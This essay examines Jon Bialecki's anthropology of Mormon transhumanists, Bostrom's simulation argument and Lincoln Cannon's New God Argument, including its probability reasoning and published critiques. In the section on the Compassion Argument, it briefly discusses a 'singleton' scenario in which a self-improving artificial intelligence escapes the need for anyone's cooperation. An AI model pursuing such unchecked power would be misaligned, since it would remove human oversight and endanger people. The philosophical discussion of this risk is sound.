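# Jon Bialecki on the simulation argument and Lincoln Cannon's New God Argument

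## Bialecki's study of Mormon transhumanists and the doctrines they start from

Lincoln Cannon, an American philosopher and technologist, first formulated the New God Argument, a piece of religious reasoning, with Joseph West in 2008. In *New God Argument Version 4.0*, Cannon (2026) concludes that people who trust humanity to become superhuman should also trust that a superhuman civilization probably created our world, and that such civilizations would probably have more compassion than we do. He claims that one hope commits people to another, and does not offer the argument as a proof that God exists. Part of it reworks the simulation argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Jon Bialecki, an anthropologist at the University of California, San Diego, has studied the Mormon transhumanists among whom the New God Argument developed, partly because the usual theories in anthropology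 gave no reason to expect such people to exist.

Mormon transhumanists are religious adherents of transhumanism, the view that technology can and should carry people beyond the present limits of the species. Transhumanists put their hopes in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival). Most are atheists. Many see religion as a competitor that offers a false immortality, and some call believers "deathists". Anthropologists had mostly explained the movement as growing where religion has lost its authority on the fate of the person and the universe. In *The Mormon Archive's First Ten Thousand Years*, Bialecki (2025) tests the fullest version of that account, by the anthropologist Abou Farman, against the Mormon Transhumanist Association (MTA), a nonprofit that joins transhumanism to Latter-day Saint thought. He finds that avowedly religious transhumanism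 differs from the secular kind in identifiable ways, which makes it harder to dismiss secular transhumanism as religion in disguise.

### The anthropologist and his fieldwork

Bialecki earned his doctorate at San Diego and also has a law degree. His first long fieldwork was among evangelicals in Southern California who spoke in tongues and prayed for healing, and it left him curious about religious authority and where it overlaps with scientific authority. In the spring of 2015 he asked the MTA's board for permission to study the association. A year later he gave its members a first report, *Doubt, hope, and speculation* (2016). He began by telling them he was neither a Mormon nor a transhumanist, though he had sympathies with both. In a later podcast interview, Scholars & Saints' *Mormon Transhumanism*, he called himself a "Gentile", the Latter-day Saint word for an outsider, and admitted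 that before the project he had thought of Mormons as a monoculture.

Bialecki uses participant observation, in which the researcher spends long periods with a group, joins in its activities, and treats its members' words and actions as the evidence. By 2020 he had followed the MTA for about five years. He had recorded well over a hundred hours of interviews, attended four annual conferences, worked through more than ten years of survey material and spent a great deal of time in the group's online forums. In the 2016 talk he explained what this adds to reading a group's texts. A critic had recently portrayed the MTA as a patriarchal movement based on the nineteenth-century theology it cites. Bialecki replied that several women sat on its board and that many, though not all, members sympathised with the campaign to ordain women. This kind of evidence can show what people do with an idea but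 not whether the idea is true, and Bialecki neither defends the members' faith nor tries to refute it.

The main result of Bialecki's study is his book *Machines for Making Gods* (2022). It describes people who believe that God intended humanity to become divine through technology, and who draw on an older Mormon habit of religious speculation to imagine how this might happen. Latter-day Saint reviewers have mostly trusted the portrait. Ryan Fairchild, in his Wayfare review *Charitable Cyborgs*, found it even-handed and recognised his own experience of church life in it. Adam McLain was more critical in Reading Religion, objecting that Bialecki relies largely on official doctrine and publications for his account of Mormonism, and so understates how much ordinary members' beliefs vary. For the doctrines described below, Bialecki is a strong source on how MTA members read them, but a weaker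 one on how widely other Latter-day Saints share that reading.

### The association and its members

Fourteen people founded the MTA in 2006. Most were men with degrees from Brigham Young University (BYU), which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the largest of the churches that trace their origins to the nineteenth-century prophet Joseph Smith. They had studied subjects such as philosophy, music and linguistics but ended up in Utah's growing technology industry. They met on internet discussion sites, where they argued about religion and tried to make sense of the machines they now worked with. They came to suspect that God meant people to fulfill some of Smith's promises about the last days through engineering. Bialecki said on the podcast that they decided to start the work themselves rather than "wait for grace".

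*Brief History of the Mormon Transhumanist Association* (Cannon, 2017) gives a membership count for every year from 2006 to 2016, including 29 in 2006, 104 in 2010, 241 in 2012 and 631 in 2016. These counts look more like a step than the exponential growth Bialecki has described, with about twenty new members a year up to 2010, more than a hundred a year from 2012 to 2014, and 69 in 2016. Bialecki's figures for later years conflict. In 2020 he wrote that the group had roughly 750 members, but in 2025 he wrote that it had passed a thousand by 2020. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *About Us* page now lists 1,268. The organisation is small by any of these counts, though Bialecki describes it as the oldest and largest association of religious transhumanists.

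Being both Mormon and transhumanist has caused friction for the Mormon Transhumanist Association (MTA). Within months of its founding, the MTA affiliated with the World Transhumanist Association, a secular umbrella body later renamed Humanity+. Cannon's chronology records that the affiliation ended in April 2010 and resumed that October. According to Bialecki, Humanity+ cut the tie, allegedly because the MTA was religious, and restored it after a change of leadership. The Church has no official position on the MTA's work, and the MTA tells inquirers that it does not speak for the Church. In the 2016 talk, Bialecki observed that Mormons and transhumanists each always see the MTA's members as belonging to the other group.

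The association's members are overwhelmingly male and mostly white, and the review *Mormon Transhumanists*, in the journal *Dialogue*, adds that they tend to be highly educated technology workers in the American West. Their beliefs vary much more. Most belong to the Church, a handful belong to other churches in Smith's tradition, and many have left but keep some attachment to Mormon culture. Cannon (2014), in *What is a Mormon Transhumanist?*, described an association that brings together atheist progressives and theist conservatives, and wrote of tension between people who might otherwise never deal with one another constructively. Bialecki found that some members had come to the group troubled by the Church's history or its positions on sexuality and race, while others were devout. An argument that circulates among them therefore has to make sense to people who disagree about whether there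 is a God.

Cannon has a similar background to the other founders. He earned a philosophy degree at BYU in 1998 and a business degree there in 2003, and he runs Thrivous, a human enhancement company, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Lincoln Cannon, MBA*. He worked in software, co-founded the MTA and was its president from 2006 to 2016. When he first presented the New God Argument, in August 2008 at Sunstone, a Mormon forum, the association had 67 members. Christopher Bradford succeeded him as president, and another co-founder, Carl Youngblood, has held the post since 2021 (Youngblood 2025, *MTA Year-End Report*). Cannon still publishes new versions of the argument and remains the movement's best-known spokesman. When the podcast's host asked Bialecki to define Mormon transhumanism, Bialecki offered to give "the poor man's Lincoln Cannon". In *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?*, Cannon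 defines it as the idea that humanity should learn how to be compassionate creators. Cannon belongs to the movement that Bialecki observes and wants to persuade people, while Bialecki wants to understand why the reasoning appeals to them.

### Four doctrines

Bialecki's explanation rests partly on four existing Mormon beliefs: that everything, including God, is matter; that miracles make use of natural law; that natural law precedes God; and that human beings may become gods. Cannon does not list any of these among the premises of the New God Argument. He notes only that one assumption, that humanity will survive to become superhuman, may be consistent with the doctrine of theosis, the belief in human deification. The four doctrines instead affect how strange or familiar the argument's conclusion sounds to a listener.

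Mainstream Christian theology holds that God is immaterial and created the universe from nothing. Smith denied both claims. In April 1843 he taught that God the Father has a body of "flesh & bones as tangible as mans" (spelling as in The Joseph Smith Papers' *Instruction, 2 April 1843, as Reported by Willard Richards*). The following month he taught that "all spirit is matter", which is now in section 131 of the *Doctrine and Covenants*, a book of the Church's scripture. On this view, spirit is a finer form of the same matter as everything else, and creation means organising elements that have always existed. A God with a body must also live somewhere, and Latter-day Saint scripture places Him near a star or planet called Kolob, which nobody has identified. It is easy to see why these doctrines attract transhumanists, since if people and gods are entirely material, nothing about them is in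 principle beyond the reach of technology.

A related belief is that God works miracles by using the laws of nature with a skill that people do not yet have, rather than by suspending them. Bialecki attributes this teaching, with some hesitation, to Brigham Young, who led the Church after Smith's death. On this view, a miracle differs from a piece of engineering only in the knowledge it requires, which people can acquire.

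The doctrine that natural law precedes God is the least secure of the four, and Bialecki treats it as an assumption implied by the teaching on miracles. Some Latter-day Saint writers reject it. McConkie and Millet, in *By the Law Men Are Cut Off*, complain that it makes God "a divine engineer, a master scientist" who discovered eternal law and now obeys it. They hold that God is the author of law and that law serves Him. Smith's April 1843 instruction does not settle the dispute, because it describes a law "irrevocably decreed in heaven" before the foundation of the world, which makes the law very old but also suggests that someone decreed it. Hawkins and Parker, in the encyclopedia entry *Divine And Eternal Law*, acknowledge that Mormon thinkers have never worked out systematically how divine law relates to other kinds. The dispute matters to Mormon transhumanists because the God whom McConkie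 and Millet reject is very nearly the one many MTA members have in mind. If God rose by mastering laws of nature that already existed, others might follow by learning the same laws, whereas if God wrote the laws, people can't count on becoming divine by studying physics.

### Becoming gods

Theosis is the doctrine that human beings can become gods, or like God. Latter-day Saints usually call it exaltation. The idea is much older than Mormonism. BYU's text of the Church essay *Becoming Like God* quotes early Christian writers such as Irenaeus and Clement of Alexandria in support of it, and Eastern Orthodox Christians still teach a form of it. Smith's version went further because he also taught that God was once a man.

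He did so most directly on 7 April 1844, at a church conference in Nauvoo, Illinois, about three months before a mob killed him. A member named King Follett had died in an accident a few weeks earlier, and Smith spoke about the dead. He said that God "was once as one of us". He also said that every person has a core that has always existed, and he compared it to a ring, which has no beginning or end. The spirits whom God sends into the world can grow until they become like Him, and Smith told his listeners that they had to learn how to be gods. He compared the process to climbing a ladder and warned that much of it would come after death. One passage in the sermon is hard to reconcile with the belief that law precedes God, because in it God finds Himself among lesser spirits and institutes the laws by which they can advance.

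No complete record of the sermon exists. Four men took notes, none in shorthand, and later editors merged their reports into the versions people now read, according to The Joseph Smith Papers' *Accounts of the "King Follett Sermon"*. Its authority is also uncertain. Dissident members denounced the teaching as blasphemy within two months, while Wilford Woodruff, one of the note-takers, said almost fifty years later that hearing it had been the strongest spiritual experience of his life. According to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *King Follett Discourse*, the sermon has never been canonized but has strongly shaped how members think about human nature and its future.

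Many Latter-day Saints know the doctrine best from a couplet by Lorenzo Snow, later the Church's fifth president: "As man now is, God once was: As God now is, man may be." According to the Church's *The Grand Destiny of the Faithful* (2011), Snow composed it in the spring of 1840, four years before the sermon, but did not teach it publicly until he knew that Smith had taught the same thing. The Church has affirmed the second line more readily than the first. When a reporter asked Gordon B. Hinckley, then president of the Church, about the first line in 1997, he answered that it led into deep theology "that we don't know very much about". He was emphatic about human progress toward godhood: "We believe in eternal progression. Very strongly." The Church's essay likewise acknowledges that little has been revealed about God's past and that the Church's teachers therefore say little about it.

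Mormon transhumanists rely on both lines. The first gives them a creator who was once in the position people are in now, and the second gives them a religious reason to want a superhuman future. Their emphasis also differs from the Church's. The essay ties exaltation to the Atonement of Jesus Christ, obedience and covenants, and states that human progress will never change God's identity as Father and God. It adds that members picture exaltation mainly through family love and service, and that few would recognise themselves in the popular image of believers who each receive a planet. The MTA does not deny the religious conditions, but its members add technology to them as one of the means God has appointed.

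Smith also taught that there are many inhabited worlds. In the Book of Moses, scripture he produced while revising the Bible by revelation, God tells Moses, "worlds without number have I created", and explains that some have passed away while others still stand. Later writers combined this teaching with theosis. Parley Pratt, an early apostle, predicted in 1855 that divine beings would visit other planets, make friends there and extend the sciences. In 1971 Kent Nielsen, a BYU philosophy professor, wrote in a Church magazine for young people that the heirs of God could look forward to organising new worlds out of unorganised matter. In his account, they would people these worlds with their own posterity and give each a saviour, so that the inhabitants might rise in their turn. Someone who grew up with these teachings supposes, before hearing any argument about computers, that worlds have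 makers and that a maker may once have been a human being in a world made by someone else.

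## From Bostrom's simulation argument to a created world

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, used no religious premises. He began with forecasts that later generations will have enormous computing power, and asked what would follow if they used some of it to run simulations of their ancestors. He called these ancestor simulations, and supposed they would be detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious. If advanced civilizations run very many of them, the great majority of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. Anyone who expects humanity to run such simulations one day therefore has to explain why they don't already live in one.

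### Minds on computers

The argument relies on an assumption from the philosophy of mind that Bostrom calls substrate-independence, which holds that a mind can run on any physical material, including silicon, that carries out the right computations. Bostrom needs only a modest version, in which copying a human brain's computations in fine detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would be enough to produce experience. He admits that the assumption is somewhat controversial but takes it as given. Someone who thinks that consciousness needs living tissue or an immaterial soul can reject the argument on that ground. Latter-day Saints who follow Smith in holding that all spirit is matter can't appeal to an immaterial soul, but they may still doubt that a computer could hold the finer matter Smith described.

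Bostrom then estimates the computing power required. Simulating one brain might take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and simulating the whole mental history of humankind between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations in total. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs that engineers can already describe, could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. It could therefore simulate that entire history in one second with at most about a millionth of its capacity. The simulators would need only enough detail to stop the inhabitants from noticing anything odd, and could leave out the microscopic world until somebody looked at it. Bostrom's estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude without affecting the argument.

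### The share of people who live in simulations

The core of the paper is a short calculation. Let p be the share of civilizations at our level that survive to a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technology that physical law allows. Let q be the share of posthuman civilizations that run ancestor simulations, and n the average number that each of those runs. Finally, let H be the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman. For every H people in an original history there are then, on average, pqn × H people in simulated ones. The share f of all people with human-like experiences who live in simulations is

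f = pqnH / (pqnH + H) = pqn / (pqn + 1).

H cancels out, so the size of the populations makes no difference. According to *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's annotated list of the debate, he and a co-author later found a bug in the original argument and proposed two repairs, each of which keeps the conclusion.

Suppose one civilization in ten becomes posthuman (p = 0.1), one in a hundred of those runs ancestor simulations (q = 0.01), and each of these runs a million (n = 1,000,000). Then pqn is 1,000 and f is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, so nearly everyone lives in a simulation. If instead only one posthuman civilization in a million runs them (q = 0.000001), pqn falls to 0.1 and f to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so ten people in eleven live in an original history.

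Both cases use the same formula, and people who accept the formula can still disagree about q. Because n is probably enormous, f can be well below 1 only if p or q is close to zero. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level reach a posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

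Bostrom then uses the share f to determine how confident a person should be that they live in a simulation. He compares the question to whether a person carries a genetic sequence that a known percentage of the population has and that has no noticeable effects. Without a test, a person should think their chance of carrying the sequence equals that percentage. In the same way, people who knew that 99.9% of people like them lived in simulations, and who had no other relevant information, should be 99.9% confident that they did too.

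Only the third proposition leads to the simulation hypothesis, the claim that our world is a simulation. Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among the three. More than twenty years later, *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) still gave the hypothesis only a "substantial probability", and Bostrom declined to put a number on it. He added that people often tell him it is obvious which proposition is true, but they choose different ones.

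A small q may not be enough to satisfy the second proposition. If q stays at one in a million but each interested civilization runs a billion simulations, pqn rises to 100 and f returns to 0.99. The proposition therefore requires almost every posthuman civilization, including any rich individuals within it, to abstain from running ancestor simulations. Bostrom suggests that these civilizations might all come to regard such simulations as cruel and enforce a ban, or all lose interest.

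Bostrom also considered what would follow if we did live in a simulation. Simulated civilizations might become posthuman and run simulations of their own, much as one computer can run a program that imitates another. Their simulators would have to suspect that they were simulated too, and reality might have many levels. Bostrom compared simulators to gods, because they would have made the world, would be far more intelligent than its inhabitants, could watch everything in it and could break its physical laws. He called these analogies loose. The simulators would be natural beings subject to the laws of their own world, and any who were simulated themselves would be at the mercy of their own simulators. In the FAQ he adds that the simulation hypothesis implies neither that an all-powerful God exists nor that one does not.

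### Cannon's Creation Argument

Cannon (2007), in *Simulation Argument and Synthetic Worlds without End*, likened layered simulations to Smith's teaching about worlds made by people who had progressed to godhood. Cannon (2008), in *Generalized Simulation Argument*, extended Bostrom's argument to any technology for making worlds. A civilization might terraform a planet, making it habitable and seeding it with life, or "cosmoform" a whole universe. He concluded that either we almost certainly live in a created world or we will almost certainly never create many worlds like our own. He stressed that this did not prove that anyone had created our world.

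The Creation Argument in version 4.0 of the New God Argument (July 2026) adds two premises in order to reach that conclusion. In slightly simplified wording, it runs:

1. Humanity probably will not become extinct before evolving into a superhuman civilization (the Courage Assumption).
2. Either humanity probably will become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilization it probably will not create many worlds that emulate its evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world (the Generalized Simulation Argument).
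3. As a superhuman civilization, humanity probably will create many worlds that emulate its evolutionary history (the Fecundity Assumption).
4. Therefore, a superhuman civilization probably created our world.

The deduction works by elimination. The Courage Assumption removes extinction and the Fecundity Assumption removes abstention, which leaves creation. (The Courage Assumption also serves as a premise of the Compassion Argument, the other half of Cannon's case.)

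One of Cannon's two changes to Bostrom's reasoning is that the makers of our world no longer need computers, so the argument can still work even if substrate-independence is false. Bostrom agrees that the same form of argument can be applied to other technologies, but warns that each application needs its own evidence. For terraforming, one would have to assume that people cannot detect whether their planet is artificial, that creatures like us would evolve on the seeded planets, and that earlier civilizations had time to seed many of them. For cosmoforming, he says it would not be very surprising to learn that nobody can make a universe. Bostrom's paper uses physics and engineering to argue that n is large, but Cannon's wider version has no comparable estimate for planets or universes.

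The other change is Cannon's use of trust. Bostrom leaves all three possibilities open, while Cannon asks people to rule out two of them because of what they hope for. The Courage Assumption goes back to the "faith position" in *New God Argument Begins* (2008), and Cannon called it the Faith Assumption until July 2026. He accepts that it may be false, but thinks that people who do not know it to be false may have practical or moral reasons to trust it and work to make it true. Cannon's *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator* (2025) describes the Fecundity Assumption in the same way. He writes that active trust in such futures makes them more probable, because people then work to bring them about.

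Someone who is sure that nobody created our world can also use elimination in the opposite direction, accepting the Generalized Simulation Argument and concluding that humanity will die out or never create worlds. Bostrom's paper similarly ends by concluding that unless we live in a simulation now, our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor simulation. Cannon therefore criticizes a particular combination of beliefs. In *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), he calls it incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. This criticism does not apply to transhumanists who expect humanity to survive but never to create worlds like ours in large numbers.

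### How much trust the conclusion needs

Bostrom's three propositions are about fractions of civilizations and of people. Cannon turns them into statements about what will probably happen to us, a change he makes explicit in his 2025 article. He concludes that if superhuman civilizations that create worlds create very many of them, a person should be nearly certain of doom, nearly certain of abstention, or nearly certain that our world was computed or created. This conclusion holds for someone who knows the true values of p and q. But someone who doesn't know them can follow Bostrom's recommendation and give each possibility about a third of their confidence.

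The difference can make the deduction fail. A woman might think it 60% likely that civilizations like ours generally survive, and 60% likely that, if they do, they generally create worlds in large numbers. She accepts both of Cannon's assumptions, since she thinks each is probably true, but she is only 36% confident that both are true. She therefore has grounds for only about 36% confidence that someone created our world. If she instead knew that 60% of civilizations survive and that 60% of the survivors create a million worlds each, f would be above 0.99999. Without such knowledge, thinking each assumption probable isn't enough, and she would need about 71% confidence in each to think a creator more likely than not.

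### From our future to our makers

Cannon's two assumptions are about what we will do, whereas p and q describe what civilizations do in general. Connecting them requires believing that humanity is typical. Bostrom gives some support for this. He sees no evidence that our species has special protection from disaster, and he writes that if we create ancestor simulations, this would be strong evidence against his first two propositions. People who expect humanity to survive because they think civilizations usually do have already accepted most of what Cannon's argument requires.

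The kind of trust Cannon recommends is a weaker basis. A patient may recover faster if she trusts that she will, and that can be a good reason for trust, but it isn't evidence about how many other patients recover. Likewise, the practical benefits of trusting in our survival are not evidence about other civilizations. Our efforts may make humanity more likely to survive, but they can't affect the past, including whether somebody created our world.

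Earlier wording avoided part of this problem. *Revised Summary of New God Argument* (Cannon, 2010) used the premise that posthumans in general probably create many worlds like those in their past. That premise directly covers any possible makers of our world, but people can't make it true through their own efforts. By *New God Argument Version 3.0* (2014), Cannon had combined all his assumptions about humanity's future into the Faith Assumption. The current version is also worded in terms of what "we" will do, which suits an appeal to trust, but the Generalized Simulation Argument then has to justify extending the claim to other civilizations.

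Brian Eggleston raised a related objection to Bostrom's own argument. He argues that we cannot be living in any of the simulations we will run, because we will have created them. Only simulations run by others count, so the result depends on how likely we thought it was, before hearing the argument, that another world exists where a civilization could run them. Cannon's version of Eggleston's formula multiplies pqn by this probability. If the probability is one in ten thousand, the result in the first worked case above falls from 0.999 to 0.09.

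Bostrom has a partial answer in his reply to people who suggest that we might belong to a very early generation. People inside an ancestor simulation would also think they were the original humans who will one day run simulations. We may be living in a copy of that history, so we can't be sure that the simulations in "our" future are ones we create. This reply works best for ancestor simulations, whose inhabitants cannot tell which generation they are in. It works less well for terraformed planets, because their inhabitants can work out the age of the universe, as we can. Because Cannon extended the argument beyond computers, he has to rely more on showing that others came first.

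Cannon (2025) tries to show this in *Technological Uniformity Saves the Simulation* with what he calls the Principle of Technological Uniformity. The principle is that if one civilization achieves a feasible and beneficial technology, other civilizations in similar conditions probably have achieved it or will do so. He appeals to the Copernican idea that we should assume we are typical unless we have evidence otherwise. He also points to repeated inventions in nature and history. Camera-like eyes evolved separately in vertebrates and the octopus lineage, powered flight evolved separately in insects, birds and bats, and people seem to have invented farming and writing independently in several parts of the world.

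These examples support the claim that similar beings in similar conditions tend to find similar solutions, but they do not show that other civilizations exist, which is what Eggleston doubts. Writing arose several times on Earth because there were several societies to invent it. The principle also allows that other civilizations may develop the technology only in the future, too late to have created us. Cannon still concludes that "we could not have become simulators unless other simulators already exist", which turns a probability into a necessity. His online calculator has the same assumption built in, since its Cannon models set the chance of earlier human-like civilizations at 1, a value users cannot change. The Copernican appeal is the better part of his reply, because being the first of many civilizations would be a surprising coincidence, but it helps little if ours is the only one.

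### Evidence from inside a created world

The evidence for a large n comes from our own physics. If we live in a simulation, that physics may have been invented for us, and the world outside may have quite different laws. Bostrom replies that if we live in a simulation, then simulations are obviously possible and the third proposition is true. If we do not, our evidence about computers is reliable and the original argument applies. Either way, he says, at least one of the three propositions holds.

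This protects Bostrom's conclusion better than it protects Cannon's. If our evidence is reliable, we do not live in a simulation, so that case can't make anyone more confident that we do. If we do live in one, we have no independent way to check how many civilizations outside survive or what they like to build. Cannon wants to establish one particular possibility, so he has to assume that the outside world resembles ours, and he does so in two places. The Fecundity Assumption concerns worlds that emulate their makers' history, so their inhabitants could infer what the outside world is like from their own. The Principle of Technological Uniformity applies only to civilizations in similar conditions. Bostrom likewise considers his method more solid for ancestor simulations than for simulations of people very unlike their makers, but he also says that the simulators' physics may or may not resemble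 ours.

A further difficulty is that a simulated civilization that ran its own simulations would use more and more of its makers' computing power. Bostrom therefore suggests that simulators might intervene, and that most civilizations might live in simulations but never run any. In his 2003 paper, he also considers that simulating a posthuman civilization might take so much computing power that the makers shut each world down just before it reaches that stage. Cannon's conclusion would then be true of our world while the Courage Assumption was false. Terraformed planets and cosmoformed universes would avoid this problem, because their inhabitants do not run on their makers' computers, but Cannon has the least evidence for these cases.

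## From a creator to faith in God: the argument as apologetics

A civilization able to create our world might be cruel, or might ignore the people in it. Bostrom's argument leaves this open. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Simulation Hypothesis* acknowledges that the hypothesis can account for a creator's power and knowledge but not, on its own, for benevolence. Cannon tries to fill this gap with the Compassion Argument, the other half of his case. Combined with the Creation Argument, it turns a claim about the origin of our world into apologetics, the reasoned defence of a religious faith.

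### Why shared power might produce compassion

In slightly simplified wording, version 4.0 of the Compassion Argument runs:

1. Humanity probably will not become extinct before evolving into a superhuman civilization (the Courage Assumption).
2. Either humanity probably will become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilization it probably will centralize power, or superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are (the Alignment Argument).
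3. As a superhuman civilization, humanity probably will decentralize power (the Decentralization Assumption).
4. Therefore, superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are.

Cannon calls the possibility of centralized power the Singleton Hypothesis. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, such as a world government or a dominant artificial intelligence. The Courage Assumption rules out extinction and the Decentralization Assumption rules out a singleton, so compassion is the only possibility left. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the Alignment Argument, the claim that a civilization with great and widely shared power will either destroy itself or become kinder.

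In *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving*, Cannon (2021) explains why he believes this. He argues that intelligence is a poor guide to goals, so we can't assume that a very clever being will want what we want. Whatever it wants, it will need resources. If it can get them without anyone's help or permission, it may or may not harm others, and nobody can safely trust it. If it needs help or permission, it has to take other people's wishes into account, which makes it more predictable. When power is spread widely, nobody can manage alone. Cannon adds that "morality is essentially cooperation", and in version 4.0 he writes that superhuman cooperation would be "practically indistinguishable from compassion".

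Cannon means less by compassion than most people do. In *Mormon Transhumanism*, Cannon (2022) defined it as a capacity to help achieve goals or to refrain from thwarting them. This definition doesn't mention feeling for people who suffer. Read literally, it doesn't even require kind behaviour, since a tyrant who could help people but never does still has the capacity. Cannon presumably means a capacity that people use, but even then a company that honours its contracts would count as compassionate toward its suppliers. *Compassion Argument* notes that Joshua Fox distinguished instrumental benevolence from axiomatic benevolence, roughly kindness as a means to something else and kindness as a basic value, and argued that superintelligence guarantees neither. Cannon's reasoning about shared power supports at most the instrumental kind.

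Shared power can also produce restraint without goodwill. Two states with nuclear weapons may leave each other alone for decades because each fears retaliation. Cannon has considered a related criticism, that breaking up central power leads to tribal violence. He replies that rival tribes only fragment power, whereas real decentralization spreads it throughout a system by design. But this distinction creates a problem when applied to a future with several armed superhuman blocs that are no kinder than we are. Either such a future counts as decentralized, and the Alignment Argument is false, or it counts as centralized, and the Decentralization Assumption has to rule out much more than a singleton.

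There are also reasons to expect a singleton. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) describes a common one, in which an artificial intelligence can modify itself and add to its own hardware. Each improvement makes further improvements easier, until at least one system is far beyond human civilization in speed, scale and coordination. Such a system might not need anyone's cooperation. Cannon (2024), in *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton*, calls singletons the greatest threat to humanity's future, yet he asks people to assume that one probably won't emerge. That assumption makes sense as a commitment to preventing a singleton, but it is a weak forecast.

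The argument for benevolence has changed more than any other part of the New God Argument. In *The New God Argument Begins*, Cannon (2008) records three "charity arguments" that he, Joseph West and Christopher Bradford presented at Sunstone. According to the argument from angels, advanced civilizations within reach could have stopped our progress but have not, which shows at least a little benevolence. According to the argument from faith, weapons improve faster than defences, so only civilizations that become more benevolent survive. According to the argument from creation, creators who suspect they have a creator will treat their creatures as they hope that creator will treat them. Cannon later kept only the second idea, as the Benevolence Argument, and the abstract in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Lincoln Cannon on the New God Argument* (2010) uses the same race between weapons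 and defences. The experimental version 3.0 was instead based on the assumption that posthumans would connect with the experiences of their creations. Later versions referred to destructive capacity, then to decentralized destructive capacity, and finally to decentralized power. Cannon describes all the earlier forms as weaker special cases of the current one. That description fits the argument from faith but not the argument from creation, which was about how creators treat their creatures and has no replacement in version 4.0.

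### The God Conclusion

The God Conclusion combines the results of the two arguments, that we probably have superhuman makers and that superhuman civilizations in general probably surpass us in compassion. Cannon says this "doesn't prove that God exists" and shows only that people who trust in our superhuman future should also trust in something that may qualify as God. In 2022 he defined God as a superhumanity that made our world and exceeds us in compassion. This God need not be all-powerful or have made the universe from nothing. The presenters in 2008 joked that some people would call them as atheistic as the biologist Richard Dawkins about a creator with those traits.

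Even if both results are true, our own creators may not be compassionate. Suppose nine out of ten superhuman civilizations are compassionate, and each creates only one world like ours because it hesitates to make people who will suffer. The tenth does not hesitate and creates a hundred. Then 100 of the 109 worlds, or about 92%, have callous creators. This is a serious possibility because, as Bostrom suggests, advanced civilizations might ban ancestor simulations as cruel, so the kindest civilizations may be the least likely to make a world like ours. Cannon also needs compassionate civilizations to create many such worlds, and none of his premises guarantees that they do.

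Cannon and his colleagues originally wrote the argument for secular people who call themselves atheists. They mostly confined religious language to the titles of its parts and tried to use assumptions that this audience already shared. The argument has particular force for atheist transhumanists, because many already hope that humanity will survive, become superhuman and create worlds. An atheist without such hopes can ignore it. Cannon concludes that atheism may entail distrust in our own potential. The 2008 presentation ended with a passage in which Dawkins wrote that godlike extraterrestrials very probably exist, and that they differ from gods in having evolved from something simpler. Since Joseph Smith's God also started as something less, Cannon told the audience that Dawkins had described what Mormons call God.

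Atheist transhumanists can avoid the argument's conclusion by denying that our descendants will create many worlds, or by rejecting a premise of the Compassion Argument. Someone who expects a singleton will reject the Decentralization Assumption, but need not be a pessimist, since a single decision-maker might govern well. The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce has questioned whether posthumans would be benevolent, which challenges the Alignment Argument. Atheists can also accept every step but decline, as Dawkins does, to use the word God for beings that evolved.

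### Wójtowicz's objections and Cannon's reply

Marek Wójtowicz, a philosopher in the theology faculty of the University of Silesia in Katowice, Poland, analysed the 2022 version of the argument in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God* (2025), published in the journal *Roczniki Filozoficzne*. That version referred to "decentralized destructive capacity" where version 4.0 refers to power. Wójtowicz examined the argument's logic first and then its content. Cannon replied a month later in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument* (2025).

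Wójtowicz pointed out that "either ... or" can mean that at least one option is true or that exactly one is. He thought the choice made no difference to the deduction, and Cannon agreed, adding that more than one option may be true. The word "probably" is a bigger problem, because people in survey research that Wójtowicz cited took it to mean anything from 45% to 85%. If 45% is enough, an event and its opposite can both be probable, and the process of elimination no longer works. The argument therefore needs a rule that "probably" means more than 50%. Cannon accepted this and said that the argument becomes stronger as people find its assumptions more probable.

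Wójtowicz also asked what the main terms mean. He asked whether a small gain in intelligence would make people superhuman, and whether humanity evolving into something else would count as extinction. He also asked whether superhuman beings would show compassion to each other, to animals or to artificial intelligence, and what value compassion would have if, as transhumanists hope, nobody suffered any more. Cannon granted that "superhumanity", "compassion" and "creation" need fuller definitions, which he said should refer to observable behaviour and technological capacities. But when he presented version 4.0 fourteen months later, he didn't define the terms or say who would receive the compassion.

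Wójtowicz thought it realistic that destructive capacity would keep growing, but found Cannon's reason for expecting compassion to grow with it "hardly convincing". Cannon conceded that the steps of the argument need more explanation. Wójtowicz also thought that the Creation Argument had more in common with science fiction than with scientific method, though he did not discuss Bostrom's calculation. Cannon promised to connect the argument more closely to Bostrom's work and to other research.

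The charge of contradiction is weaker. Cannon expects superhumanity to come from humanity and also concludes that superhumanity created humanity, and Wójtowicz argued that these cannot both be true. Cannon replied with what he calls generational recursion. One superhuman civilization can exist before us and another after us, just as a woman can be one person's daughter and another person's mother. He is right that this involves no contradiction, but the objection was understandable because his earlier wording used "superhumanity" for both our makers and our descendants, and defined it as descended from *Homo sapiens*. Version 4.0 removes most of the confusion by referring to "a superhuman civilization".

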